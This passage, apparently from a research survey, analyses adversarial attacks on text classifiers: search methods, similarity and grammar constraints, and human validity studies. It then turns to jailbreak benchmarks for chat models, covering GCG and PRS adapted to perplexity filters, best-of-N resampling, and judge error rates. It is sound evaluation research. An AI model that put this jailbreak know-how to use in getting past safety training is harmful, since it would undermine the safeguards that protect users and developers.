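Continued sampling matched deletion ranking, but the comparison isn't fair. To let the baseline make another pass over the words, Berger and colleagues had to drop the rule against changing a word twice, which still applied to the established methods. In their pseudocode, each new substitute is a neighbour of the current word, so a word could be replaced by a neighbour and then by that neighbour's neighbour. Continued sampling therefore had a larger search space than the methods it matched.

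The result for random order with the best substitute is better evidence because this method follows the rule. It came within half a point of deletion ranking on both datasets while using fewer queries, so ranking the words gains almost nothing in this search space.

DiscreteZOO's lead on SNLI is odd, because in so small a search space, a wide beam search should find a successful attack on nearly every text that has one. DiscreteZOO may reach altered texts that the other methods can't, because its pseudocode allows several moves per word.

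### Almost nothing to search

The embeddings cover 65,713 words. At a minimum similarity of 0.9, the average word has 0.72 allowed neighbours. Among words that have any, the average is 2.63, so only about 27% of words have a neighbour. These averages weight rare and common words equally, so the figures for words in the reviews may differ. The part-of-speech and BERTScore tests also remove more candidates.

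Lee and colleagues give a formula that shows why this matters. Let c_i be the number of options for word i, counting the word itself. The space has c_1 × c_2 × … × c_n texts, but a search that visits each word once in a fixed order considers at most

(c_1 − 1) + (c_2 − 1) + … + (c_n − 1) + 1

of them. With twelve changeable words and 50 substitutes for each, that is 601 texts out of about 3 × 10^20. If only one word can change, the two numbers are equal, and every method that tries all the substitutes gets the same result.

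Most MR sentences are probably closer to the second case. Successful attacks in this space changed about a tenth of the words, or two in a typical sentence. Suppose four words can change, each has three substitutes, and the BERTScore minimum allows at most two changes. That gives 12 texts with one change and 54 with two, or 66 in all. A full beam search of width 8 would test at least 60 of them. Particle swarm could test at most six texts that beam search had not, however many queries it used.

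DiscreteZOO's results also suggest that the search space was tiny. The method samples neighbours at random, yet its success rate on MR was the same to one decimal place in all three runs. It could sample up to ten neighbours but had only two or three to draw from, so it had usually tried every option before it needed a gradient.

### When more substitutions are allowed

Berger and colleagues also ran every attack without constraints, keeping only the limit to the 50 nearest neighbours. In an appendix, they report a third test with both similarity thresholds lowered from 0.9 to 0.7. The table shows these MR results beside those Yoo and colleagues obtained in their HowNet space, which has no similarity limit for individual words.

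| Method | Embeddings, 0.9 | HowNet | Embeddings, 0.7 | No constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random substitute | 11.5% | not tested | 33.6% | 68.3% |
| Random, continued sampling | 17.3% | not tested | 63.9% | 98.7% |
| Random order, best substitute | 16.8% | 48.8% | 76.7% | 99.6% |
| Deletion ranking | 17.0% | 53.6% | 78.8% | 99.8% |
| Greedy | 20.6% | 78.6% | 84.6% | 100.0% |
| Beam, width 8 | 21.8% | 81.2% | 90.2% | 100.0% |
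| Particle swarm | 22.0% | 82.4% | not tested | 100.0% |

The search methods perform similarly in the tightest search space and with no constraints, and differ more in between. The gap between random order and the best method is 5 points in the tightest space, 14 with the thresholds at 0.7, 34 in the HowNet space, and less than half a point with no constraints.

The size of the space can't be the whole explanation, because success rates are higher at 0.7 than with HowNet but the gap is smaller. The strict BERTScore minimum in the HowNet space probably matters too, since a search that can make only a few changes is more likely to fail if it changes the wrong words.

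The search methods differ much less on SNLI. Random order trails the best method by about 3 points both in the tightest search space and at 0.7, and by 7 points with HowNet. The attacked sentences are so short that even a random order soon reaches the important words.

At 0.7 on MR, most of the gain comes from comparing substitutes. Trying every substitute for a word instead of one at random, while still visiting the words in random order, raises the success rate by 43 points and the number of queries from 9 to 55. Ranking the words by deletion adds only 2 more points. Continued sampling suits an attacker with very few queries, since it reaches 63.9% with an average of 18, although it again has the advantage of changing words twice.

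DiscreteZOO's gradient estimate did badly even when more substitutions were allowed. At 0.7, DiscreteZOO succeeded on 60.5% of MR sentences with 66 queries, while deletion ranking reached 78.8% with about the same number. Tight constraints therefore do not explain DiscreteZOO's poor performance. Ten samples may be too few to estimate a direction in an embedding space with hundreds of dimensions.

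Moving to the nearest real word can also undo much of the gain from following the direction. *Step by Step Loss Goes Very Far* (Gaiński and Bałazy, 2023) measured this loss in a white-box attack that optimises a blend of possible words at every position. BERT still classified 43.7% of AG News training texts correctly when the attack converted all positions to real words at once, but only 2.7% when it converted one position at a time and re-optimised the rest after each step. The attack used the victim's true gradients and replaced fixed similarity thresholds with penalties in the score, so its success isn't evidence that DiscreteZOO works well, but it suggests that the conversion step is partly responsible for DiscreteZOO's weak results.

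### Are the tasks too easy and the constraints too strict?

Berger and colleagues conclude that the benchmark's tasks are "too easy" and its constraints "too strict" for meaningful research on search methods. Their evidence that the constraints are too strict is good for the search space they tested, but it doesn't extend to the whole benchmark, because the original HowNet results on MR already separated the methods by more than 30 points. Their appendix also shows that lowering two thresholds brings back large differences between the methods.

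Success rates in the tightest space are also close partly because so few sentences can be solved. If only about 22% of sentences have a valid text that fools the victim, no two methods can differ by more than 22 points. Of those solvable sentences, greedy search found up to 94%, deletion ranking at most 77% (17.0/22.0), and the random baseline at most 52%. These differences are noticeable even if the overall success rates look close.

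The claim that the tasks are too easy rests mainly on the test without constraints, where the farthest-word rule alone succeeded on 78% of MR sentences and 81% of SNLI pairs. But many of those changes would alter the correct label, and the crude methods also rewrote much more of the text. On MR, greedy search changed 9% of the words, deletion ranking 16%, continued sampling 38% and the random baseline 51%. A better search still helps here by changing fewer words, a benefit that success rates alone don't measure.

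Berger and colleagues also call the victim models "very brittle", because picking one of three very similar words is often enough to change the label. On MR, however, a random choice changed the label for about one sentence in nine, and even particle swarm failed on 78% of the sentences. These results show a real weakness in the victim, but they also make it hard to call the task too easy.

A threshold that is right for preserving meaning can be too strict for comparing search methods. To measure a classifier's robustness, the constraints need to match what readers accept, and that may leave very little to search. A comparison of search methods needs many texts that have a successful attack that takes some work to find.

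### Where the rerun differs from the original

The researchers' code, StatNLP's *DiscreteZoo*, is built on both TextAttack and the original benchmark's code, so the two sets of results should agree closely, and they mostly do. On MR in the tightest search space, greedy search, both beam searches and deletion ranking have the same success rates as in the original benchmark. But the success rate of PWWS ranking fell from 21.0% to 18.6%, and that of the genetic algorithm from 21.8% to 19.4%.

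A change of score probably explains this pattern. Yoo and colleagues used 1 − F_y, while the rerun reports results with ZOO's score, which on a two-label task is the log of the odds against the correct label. Both scores put the texts in the same order, and greedy, beam and deletion searches use only that order. PWWS also uses the size of the differences in its softmax, as does the genetic algorithm when it draws parents. If hiding a word lowers the victim's confidence from 95% to 60%, 1 − F_y gives that word 1.4 times the softmax weight of a word with no effect, and ZOO's score gives it nearly 13 times. These two methods look like exceptions to Berger and colleagues' report of no difference between the two scores.

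The genetic algorithm's query count is harder to explain. It rose from 516 to 2,659 on MR and from 78 to 1,329 on SNLI, so the published figures for this search space differ by a factor of five or more. TextAttack's change log records a correction to query counts that had been too low, but the counts for greedy search and particle swarm barely changed. TextAttack's genetic search also has an option to stop when no candidate improves the score, which is off by default in the published code. If the original benchmark had it switched on, that might explain the lower counts.

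### Random baselines on longer texts and newer attacks

Both of Berger and colleagues' datasets consist of short texts, and random sampling seems to do much worse on long ones. *BufferSearch* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested continued sampling on IMDB reviews with BERT as the victim. The sampling lowered the model's accuracy from 90.9% to only 62.8%, a success rate of about 31%. The paper's own attack lowered accuracy to 11.7%. That attack records how well each substitution worked against the victim in earlier texts and uses a statistical test to skip those unlikely to help.

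However, random sampling had a budget of 125 queries and BufferSearch had 502, so some of the gap may come from random sampling stopping early. But by then it had already changed 10.7% of the words, compared with 4.2% for BufferSearch. In a review of a couple of hundred words, most randomly chosen words have little influence on the label. Random order also did worse in the original benchmark, reaching 72.3% on Yelp with HowNet, compared with 91.9% for deletion ranking.

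The order in which an attack tries words also matters in some attacks on short texts. *LimeAttack* (2023) describes an attack that uses only the victim model's predicted label and ranks words with LIME. Replacing that ranking with a random choice lowered the success rate against BERT by 9% on MR and 6% on SST-2, and increased the number of queries. In Berger and colleagues' tightest search space, replacing deletion ranking with a random order lowered the success rate on MR by 0.2 points.

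A small query budget can hide such differences, as a small search space can. In *PivotAttack*'s comparison at 100 queries per text, three label-only attacks succeeded on 18.6%, 18.5% and 18.2% of Amazon reviews, but their success rates on MR differed by up to 6 percentage points.

*JevAdvBench* (2026) applies a similar baseline to models trained by reinforcement learning to make calibrated decisions, a newer kind of victim. A single proposed change to the input altered 13.1% of decisions, and a full search altered 43.2%. Attacks that ended within the first 24 queries, roughly one round of the search, altered 29.0% of decisions. About half of the gain therefore came from having more proposals to choose from in the first round, and the rest came from later rounds, which could use the victim's earlier answers.

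## Do people accept the examples that pass the automatic constraints?

A controlled comparison of search methods shows which one finds the most texts that pass the constraints, but this is of little use if people would reject those texts. Jin and colleagues claimed that TextFooler preserves a text's meaning, its grammar, and the label a human reader would give it. Morris and colleagues cast doubt on the claims about meaning and grammar, and other researchers then tested more attacks. Their results differ widely, mostly because they asked people different questions.

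### Which label would a reader give?

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) surveyed 378 adults about nine word-level attacks from TextAttack. The attacks targeted versions of DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, trained on IMDB, MR and Yelp reviews, and no text had more than 50 words. Each participant read five altered texts and five unrelated originals, one at a time. They labelled each one positive or negative and said whether they thought a computer had altered it. Later they saw altered texts beside the originals and rated from 1 to 4 how well the meaning was preserved.

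Participants gave the correct label to 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the originals.

| Attack | Source of new words | Correct label | Suspected of alteration | Meaning kept (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved genetic | Embeddings | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | Embeddings | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | Embeddings | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Faster genetic | Embeddings | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
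| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-ATTACK | Language model | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| Particle swarm | HowNet | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | Language model | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | Language model | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |

The last five attacks differed significantly from the originals. Readers labelled examples from BAE and CLARE, a 2021 attack that also uses a masked language model, little better than if they had guessed between two labels. The four attacks without a significant difference all take their replacement words from counter-fitted embeddings, which keep antonyms apart. Separating antonyms probably matters more for preserving a sentiment label than anything in the search. But each attack had only about 200 judgements, and the test could have missed a drop of a few points because it used a strict 1% cutoff on so few judgements.

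Dyrmishi and colleagues say that people would put 28.14% of the altered texts in a different class. That overstates the damage, because people also mislabelled 11.22% of the originals. Let c be the share of altered texts whose sentiment really flipped, and suppose readers make mistakes equally often on both kinds of text. Then

0.8878 × (1 − c) + 0.1122 × c = 0.7186

which gives c ≈ 22%. If the damaged texts became ambiguous instead, so that readers had to guess, the same sum gives about 44%.

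The attacks did much worse at going unnoticed. Participants suspected 60.3% of the altered texts, compared with 21.4% of the originals, and they identified 52.4% of the changed words when told how many there were. Only the faster genetic attack aroused less suspicion than BAE, but BAE tied for the worst result on labels. The words BERT suggests to BAE fit the sentence but can reverse its meaning.

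Dyrmishi and colleagues' conclusion that grammar errors don't make people more suspicious looks wrong. Their survey asked whether a text "respects grammar rules", so "yes" means that it has no errors, but the results tables seem to count "yes" as an error. Participants suspected 73.0% of the texts for which the answer was "no" and 44.6% of those for which it was "yes". If "no" means errors, bad grammar makes a text much more suspicious. Reversed labels would also explain why BERT-ATTACK was reported to have the fewest errors when people read its texts alone, but added the most when they compared them with the originals.

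### When people write the attacks

Algorithms may produce poor texts because of their own flaws or because good word-level attacks are rare. To investigate this, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, asked 43 crowdworkers to attack RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, by editing 170 IMDB reviews. Participants could only replace single words, as an algorithm would, and had to preserve the meaning and grammar. They saw the model's confidence after each change, and colours marked the words it relied on most. Other people then rated the sentiment and naturalness of the edited reviews and of the versions that four TextAttack recipes produced from the same reviews.

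| Attacker | Fooled the model | Kept the sentiment, of those | Both | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% | 11 |
| Faster genetic | 38.2% | 86% | 33% | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% | 293 |
| Particle swarm | 100.0% | 82% | 82% | 140,956 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% | 515 |

The "Both" column multiplies the two before it. It is approximate, because Mozes and colleagues left out texts with an exactly neutral rating.

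People did worse than any of the algorithms at keeping the sentiment, even though they were instructed to keep it. Without the rules on meaning and grammar, they had fooled the model on 86% of reviews. The rules therefore made the task much harder, and some participants may not have followed them strictly. Naturalness ratings did not differ significantly between the human attacks and the successful attacks from any of the algorithms.

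The gap in queries is less impressive than it looks because the count for people excludes the queries needed to colour the words. Colouring them takes at least one query per word, which would add a couple of hundred for a typical IMDB review.

TextFooler's 92% is surprising after the ratings it received from Morris and colleagues' judges. One possible explanation is that a long review can keep its label even if the individual swaps are terrible. For example, one review called a film one of the "dullest" its writer had ever seen, and TextFooler changed the word to "neatest", reversing its meaning. Readers still gave the review the most negative rating possible, since the rest of it was plainly hostile.

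### Do the swaps themselves keep the meaning?

In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) took 100 word swaps from each of four attacks and showed each swap to crowdworkers in an 11-word window, with the changed word highlighted. The workers rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, that the change preserved the meaning. Only 24% of TextFooler's swaps averaged above 5 ("somewhat agree"), compared with 13% for PWWS, 7% for BERT-ATTACK and 3% for BAE.

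An attack usually changes several words. Hauser and colleagues count an altered text as valid only if every swap in it is valid, and they estimate the share of valid texts as

P(valid) = Σ p(i) × qⁱ

where p(i) is the probability that an attack changes i words and q is the share of swaps that people accept. With q = 0.24, a text with one swap has a 24% chance of being valid, and a text with three has a 1.4% chance. Averaged over the lengths of real attacks, about 4% of TextFooler's successes are valid and about 1% of BAE's. This is the source of their headline figure that 96% to 99% of successful attacks don't preserve meaning.

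The formula assumes that the swaps in a text are independent. Hauser and colleagues argue that this makes the estimate generous to the attacks, partly because people are less likely to accept several changes together than each one alone. But good swaps may also cluster in certain texts, such as those full of words with many close synonyms. If every text's swaps were either all good or all bad, the extreme case, TextFooler's share of acceptable texts would be nearer a quarter than 4%. The 96% to 99% estimate is therefore much less certain than the low acceptance of single swaps, for which the evidence is solid.

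For *Adversarial GLUE*, a robustness benchmark, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) ran a range of attacks on five language tasks and discarded about 90% of the resulting examples. The abstract says that around 90% changed the meaning or misled human annotators, but the body of the paper says that automatic filters removed 60% to 80% before any person saw them, because they failed to fool two further models or changed more than 15% of the words.

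Five annotators then labelled each remaining text, which survived only if at least four agreed and the majority chose the original label. Low agreement removed 30% to 40% of these texts and a changed label removed another 20% to 30%, so between 30% and 55% survived, depending on how the two percentages combine. The selection criteria also distort this estimate. The limit on changed words favours good texts, while the requirement to fool all three models may favour bad ones, because every competent model should change its label if a change alters the correct answer.

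### Why the filters let bad texts through

*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) traces these failures, which the automatic constraints were supposed to catch, to the lists of candidate words. It examines 26,600 swaps that PWWS made in AG News texts. Only 20.2% of the swaps used a synonym for the sense the old word had in its sentence, while 75.4% used a synonym for a different sense. In "I highly recommend it", for example, "commend" can replace "recommend", but WordNet also lists "urge", which belongs to a different sense.

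Substitutes drawn from word embeddings and BERT were no better. Among a word's 30 nearest neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings, an average of 0.22 were synonyms in the right sense, 1.01 were synonyms in a wrong sense, and 1.55 were other forms of the same word. The remaining words, roughly 27, were neither synonyms nor antonyms according to WordNet. BERT's suggestions for a blank included even fewer synonyms and occasionally an antonym.

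These counts probably understate the candidates' quality somewhat. Chiang and Lee used software to guess each word's sense, and an acceptable replacement need not share a WordNet entry with the original. People accepted 24% of the swaps that TextFooler made, although only about 4% of the candidates in its embedding space were synonyms of any sense. TextFooler's constraints may explain some of that gap, because they had already removed some of the candidates.

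Word similarity is useful only for removing the worst candidates. Chiang and Lee measured how well it separates right-sense synonyms from each kind of bad substitute, on a scale where 1 is perfect and, by their account, 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.98 against antonyms and at least 0.90 against random words, but only 0.63 against wrong-sense synonyms. It scored 0.43 against other forms of the same word, such as "recommends" for "recommend", because these forms tend to be closer to the original word than right-sense synonyms are. A stricter similarity threshold therefore favours swaps that keep the meaning but break the grammar.

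LanguageTool, the automatic grammar checker, misses many grammatical errors. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news texts in which it found no errors and put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form. LanguageTool reported 0.97 errors per text. They had noticed that TFAdjusted, the stricter version of TextFooler, often made this kind of swap, so its zero rate of new grammatical errors was partly due to LanguageTool missing them. Dyrmishi and colleagues found a similar gap. LanguageTool flagged 17.7% of altered texts, while participants saw new errors in 40.6%.

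Sentence encoders have a different weakness. When Chiang and Lee replaced words with antonyms, the average USE similarity to the original fell almost exactly as it did with synonyms, so no threshold could separate the two. The similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or above even when they replaced up to ten words with random common ones. TextAttack's minimum of 0.2 for BERT-ATTACK would accept nearly all of these changes.

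The text that each candidate is compared with matters as much as the threshold. Hauser and colleagues reran TextFooler with its usual sentence threshold, but compared each candidate with the original text instead of the previous version. The success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on short Yelp reviews. Removing the sentence test altogether raised the original rates only to 88.8% and 91.4%, so the test hardly constrains the attack as TextFooler normally applies it.

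### Fooling the judge

A similarity model is also a neural network, so an attack can fool it in the same way as the victim model. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) gives an example from a task like SNLI, in which "Two men are sitting down" becomes "Two women are standing down". The victim correctly changes its answer from entailment to contradiction. If the sentence encoder still rates the two texts as similar, the attack attributes the encoder's mistake to the victim. Morris calls such a text a second-order adversarial example.

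To measure how easily this happens, he built two attacks in TextAttack. The ordinary one swaps words for WordNet synonyms until the victim changes its label. The other ignores the victim and attacks the similarity model S directly. It swaps words for WordNet antonyms and succeeds if at least three words have changed and

S(x, x′) ≥ ε

still holds. In both attacks, GPT-2 rejects words that are too unlikely in context.

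As ε falls, both attacks succeed more often. Morris plots the success rate of the ordinary attack against that of the antonym attack and divides the area under the curve by the product of the two attacks' highest success rates. If those rates are 0.7 and 0.3 and the area is 0.105, the score is 0.105 / (0.7 × 0.3) = 0.5. A good constraint lets many ordinary attacks through before it lets antonyms through, so its score is close to 1.

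Morris tested three victim models on each of SNLI, SST-2 and MR, with 100 texts per attack. USE scored higher than BERTScore in all nine cases, by 0.73 to 0.59 for BERT on SNLI but by only 0.383 to 0.382 for BERT on MR. He concludes that USE is effective and BERTScore "nearly ineffectual". The USE scores don't really support "effective", because a score of 0.5 means that loosening the threshold lets in both kinds of text at the same relative rate, and USE scored below 0.5 in five of the six sentiment cases.

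Morris also found ordinary successes more than twice as often as antonym ones at any given threshold, and inferred that most published adversarial examples may be genuine. But no person checked the ordinary successes. The difficulty of deliberately inserting three antonyms is also weak evidence of how often a synonym attack changes the meaning by accident.

Given this result, many of the successes in the HowNet space of Yoo and colleagues' ten-search benchmark are probably texts that readers would reject, because BERTScore was the only similarity test there. The ranking of the search methods may still be right, since judges in Morris and colleagues' swap rated the texts from both searches about equally. But a very thorough search has more chances to find texts that a filter wrongly accepts, and nobody has collected ratings for most of the methods in the benchmark.

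### Too loose and too strict at once

These studies find that the usual constraints are too loose, but Berger and colleagues found that the tightened constraints left almost no substitutes to search. This conflict arises partly because they tested different thresholds. TextFooler's default word threshold is 0.5, and the benchmark's is 0.9.

A single threshold can be too strict and too lenient at the same time. Suppose an attack has 100 candidate swaps, and readers would accept 20 of them. A strict threshold lets through eight swaps, three of them good synonyms and five of them wrong verb forms. It has rejected 17 of the 20 good swaps, yet most of the swaps it let through are bad. These numbers are invented, but Chiang and Lee measured the same mechanism.

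In Hauser and colleagues' ratings, the chance that people accept a swap rises strongly with both word and sentence similarity, so the thresholds are informative. But people also accepted some swaps well below 0.9, which TFAdjusted would reject. When Hauser and colleagues raised TextFooler's thresholds to 0.8 for words and 0.9 for sentences, still measured from the original text, its success rate dropped to 7.5% on AG News and 11.1% on Yelp. They conclude that BERT is much more robust than the attack papers suggest. That may well be true, but the rates are also low because the filter excluded some good attacks from the search.

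Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. Comparing search methods requires a filter that makes fewer of both. Chiang and Lee suggest checking a word's sense before swapping it and using sentence encoders that respond to small changes in meaning.

### Language models as judges

Larger language models might filter examples better, and some recent work uses them to decide whether an altered text is valid. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compared the judgments of a small Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with those of two human annotators on 150 examples. When judging whether two texts meant the same, the model agreed with the annotators at a Cohen's kappa of 0.68 and 0.64, and the annotators agreed with each other at 0.63. The standard error of each figure is about 0.06 with 150 examples,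 so the model agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other.

*Unveiling the Achilles' Heel of NLG Evaluators* (2024) describes a harder case, because the evaluator used to judge the examples also guides the search for them. The victims are automatic systems that score generated text, such as summaries and dialogue responses. The search looks for texts that the victim scores differently from a stronger evaluator, which stands in for a person. PhD students checked a sample of the results, along with texts from TextFooler and BERT-ATTACK. The highest agreement between any two students was 77%, and the evaluator's agreement with them was close to that. This is not very high for a yes-or-no question. If both answers were equally common, two people guessing would agree half the time, and 77% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.54.

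The right way to test a judge inside a search loop is to check the attack's own output. A judge that agrees with people on a random sample of ordinary text pairs can still get some pairs wrong, and a search that tries thousands of candidates will tend to find those errors, as Morris's antonym attack did with USE.

*Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) uses language models to write the altered texts but two linguists to judge them, citing the poor match between automatic measures and human judgement in that year's CheckThat! competition. The linguists saw each original with two altered versions, one from the new method and one from a baseline, in random order. They chose the version that better preserved the meaning and the one that read more naturally, and could also answer "both" or "neither". This comparison needs no threshold,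 but it only shows which of the two attacks is better, and both may be bad.

### Attackers who don't need to hide

All of this assumes that an altered text should pass as an ordinary one. A spammer or someone posting abuse has little reason to care whether readers notice an odd word, as long as the message gets through. For them, the 72% of texts that kept their label in the 2023 survey matters much more than the 60% that looked suspicious.

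*Adversarial GLUE* applies roughly this standard. Wang and colleagues kept texts with visible typos as long as the annotators agreed on the original label. On MultiNLI, 8.9% of TextBugger's attacks, which misspell words, both fooled the models and survived the filtering, compared with 1.6% of TextFooler's. Requiring the text to look untouched would have excluded many of TextBugger's successes, although a spammer could have used them.

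Dyrmishi and colleagues reply that phishing and fake news have to persuade someone. An email with strange vocabulary may get past the filter and still fail to persuade its reader. Such an attacker needs text that keeps its label and escapes suspicion, and no more than about 40% of the texts in their survey can have done both. They accept that the right criteria depend on the attacker, and that human judgement matters less if the target system never involves or affects people. None of their nine attacks was best on every criterion, and for six of them, no single rival did better on every criterion. They therefore ask researchers to state which system and attacker they are considering and to justify their validity rules for that case.

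## Have comparisons of attacks on generative language models been controlled?

After 2022, attack research moved from classifiers to chat models. The attacker now usually wants an answer that the developer trained the model to refuse to give, and an input that succeeds is called a jailbreak. The attacker is normally the person who reads the reply, so the altered text no longer has to fool anyone else.

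This greatly changes two of TextAttack's four parts. The goal function previously checked whether a label had changed. Now it must check whether a reply of perhaps several hundred words provides what was requested, usually by using a trained classifier or a second language model, called a judge.

Attacks on generative models mostly drop the constraints on the input's meaning and grammar. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which presents a toolkit for this research, explains that attackers can type almost anything into a chat model, and that text has no natural measure of distance to limit them by. The remaining limits are on how natural the text looks, how long it is, or how much computation the attack uses. Meaning still matters in the output, because a reply should count as a success only if it answers the original request.

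If an attack may use almost any input, some input probably works for most requests, so a high success rate is possible. The reported rate then depends heavily on how long the attack may search and on what the judge counts as a success.

### What became of the four parts

*EasyJailbreak* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides attacks into components much as TextAttack does. AdversariaLLM is closer to OpenAttack, with separate modules for datasets, models, attacks and evaluation.

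| TextAttack | EasyJailbreak | AdversariaLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Goal function | Evaluator | One of 13 judges in a companion package |
| Transformation | Mutator | Inside each attack |
| Constraints | Constraint | Inside each attack |
| Search method | Selector, plus the attack loop | Inside each attack |

EasyJailbreak uses the word "constraint" differently from TextAttack. TextAttack's constraints determine which successful attacks are valid, while EasyJailbreak's save queries by dropping candidates that would fail anyway. Only two of the 12 recipes that Zhou and colleagues list have a constraint. One recipe's constraint removes prompts that have gone off topic, and the other's removes prompts that have become harmless.

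In AdversariaLLM, a researcher can easily change the judge but would have to rewrite an attack to change its search. *JailbreakEval* (2024) describes a toolkit only for judges, which can match refusal phrases, run a classifier, query a chat model or combine several judgments by vote. *OpenRT* (2026) covers 37 attacks in another modular framework.

Shared code matters here too, because implementation details can change an attack's measured success rate. AdversariaLLM corrected how attack code splits text into tokens, which raised the success rate by up to 28% on some models with the same attack, data and model weights.

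### Fixing the length of the reply

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, found at least nine different evaluation setups in earlier work, with little overlap in the attacks compared. None of the setups standardised the length of the victim model's reply. Many papers counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no phrase from a list of refusals, and a reply cut off early is less likely to contain one. Varying the length changed success rates by up to 30%.

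Mazeika and colleagues fixed the length of replies at 512 tokens and trained a classifier to judge them. They also tested judges on awkward cases, such as a reply that begins with a refusal and then complies, and many of the earlier judges did badly. They used the new setup to compare 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences. No attack worked well on every model, and every model was vulnerable to at least one attack.

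HarmBench used the same requests, reply length and judge for every attack, but did not control the amount of searching. EasyJailbreak's benchmark did not control it either. For that benchmark, Zhou and colleagues ran 11 attacks on 10 models, with GPT-4 Turbo as the only judge, and gave each attack the settings from its own paper.

### One fluency filter for five attacks

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, came closer to a shared search space. They tested five attacks on ten models with the same 300 requests, safety instructions and judge, and required every prompt to pass the same fluency test.

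The test uses counts of neighbouring token pairs in a trillion tokens of ordinary text. P(w_n | w_(n−1)) is the share of times that token w_n follows the token before it. For each run of eight tokens, which has seven pairs, the perplexity is

PPL = ( ∏ 1/P(w_n | w_(n−1)) )^(1/7), for n from 2 to 8

A prompt fails if this value exceeds 38,276 anywhere, a limit that 99.9% of ordinary text passes. The limit is lenient, since a run passes even if its pairs have a typical probability of only 1 in 38,000.

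The first two attacks in the table often produce gibberish, and the filter blocked almost all their original prompts. Boreiko and colleagues then restricted each attack to candidates that pass the filter. The table gives success rates averaged over the ten models.

| Attack | Main search procedure | Without the filter | Adapted to the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | Random substitutions | 89% | 82% |
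| GCG | Gradient-guided substitutions | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | Genetic algorithm | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | Rewriting by a language model | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | Beam search | 10% | 10% |

PRS and GCG ranked first and second once they were adapted to the filter, but would have ranked last if it had only been applied to the finished prompts. BERT-ATTACK's similarity test raised the same issue of whether to apply a check during the search or afterwards.

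The table doesn't show that random substitution is the best search method, because PRS also wraps the request in a hand-written template and each attack changes a different part of the prompt. The compute budgets weren't strictly equal either. Boreiko and colleagues counted the arithmetic operations (FLOPs) that each attack used, but they kept each attack's own stopping rule.

The strictness of the filter mattered a lot, as it did for synonym attacks. On the first 50 requests, the adapted PRS succeeded against the smallest Llama 2 model 62% of the time, but at most about 25% of the time when the filter let through only 95% of ordinary text. The filter's threshold is easier to justify than a minimum sentence similarity, because a provider can decide what share of ordinary messages it is willing to reject. The share a filter actually rejects depends on who the users are. The original filter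 rejected 0.3% of the requests in English and 69% of their Finnish translations.

### Equal numbers of tries

Chat models usually choose their words partly at random, so an attacker can simply ask again. If each reply has a probability p of being a success, the chance of at least one success in K replies is

1 − (1 − p)^K

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses the probability of at least one success in repeated tries to criticise a published comparison in which a new attack beat GCG by 89% to 31%. The new attack drew 392 replies per request and picked the most promising, while GCG got one. If each try had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 independent tries would succeed 98% of the time.

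They also sent each of 160 unaltered requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times, at a setting that makes replies very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of 17 attacks in an earlier benchmark had reached 88% on the same model, though with a different judge. A new attack allowed many tries should therefore have to beat plain repetition.

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, equalised the number of tries. They ran 11 attacks on five models with 200 HarmBench requests and one judge, Llama Guard 4, and allowed at most 100 calls to the victim per request. Against an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, the ranking depended on the budget:

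| Attack | Within 5 calls | Within 100 calls |
|---|---|---|
| TAP, which uses a second language model to search a tree of prompts | 60.5% | 91.5% |
| Best-of-N, which makes random changes and tries again | 43.5% | 96.0% |

If the two attacks' results were independent, TAP's lead at 5 calls would be about three and a half standard errors, and Best-of-N's lead at 100 calls would be just under two. The reversal is therefore likely but not certain.

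Across the five models, Best-of-N averaged 81%, higher than six of the seven attacks that rely on a second language model. The seventh averaged 99% and needed only about four calls to the victim, but it made many calls to its own model, which He et al. count separately. Their budget leaves out prompt length, the price of calls and the human work of writing templates.

*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) instead measures the total computation of an attack in FLOPs, including that used by the attacker's model and the judge, so that very different attacks can be compared on one scale. He et al. object that outsiders can't measure FLOPs for a closed model, and that a provider may suspend an account for sending too many suspicious requests, however little computation they take. The fair budget depends on which resource limits the attacker.

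### Judges differ in strictness

A lenient judge inflates the success rate by counting outputs in which the victim model may not have complied. Loose constraints have a similar effect in synonym attacks, where they admit altered inputs that may not be valid.

Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected success rate as

reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Boreiko and colleagues measured both kinds of error on 2,000 replies that people had labelled. They gave the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model two different sets of judging instructions. One set missed 42% of the successes and wrongly accepted 3% of the failures. The other missed 6% and accepted 10%. If the true rate were 50%, the first judge would report about 31% and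 the second 52%.

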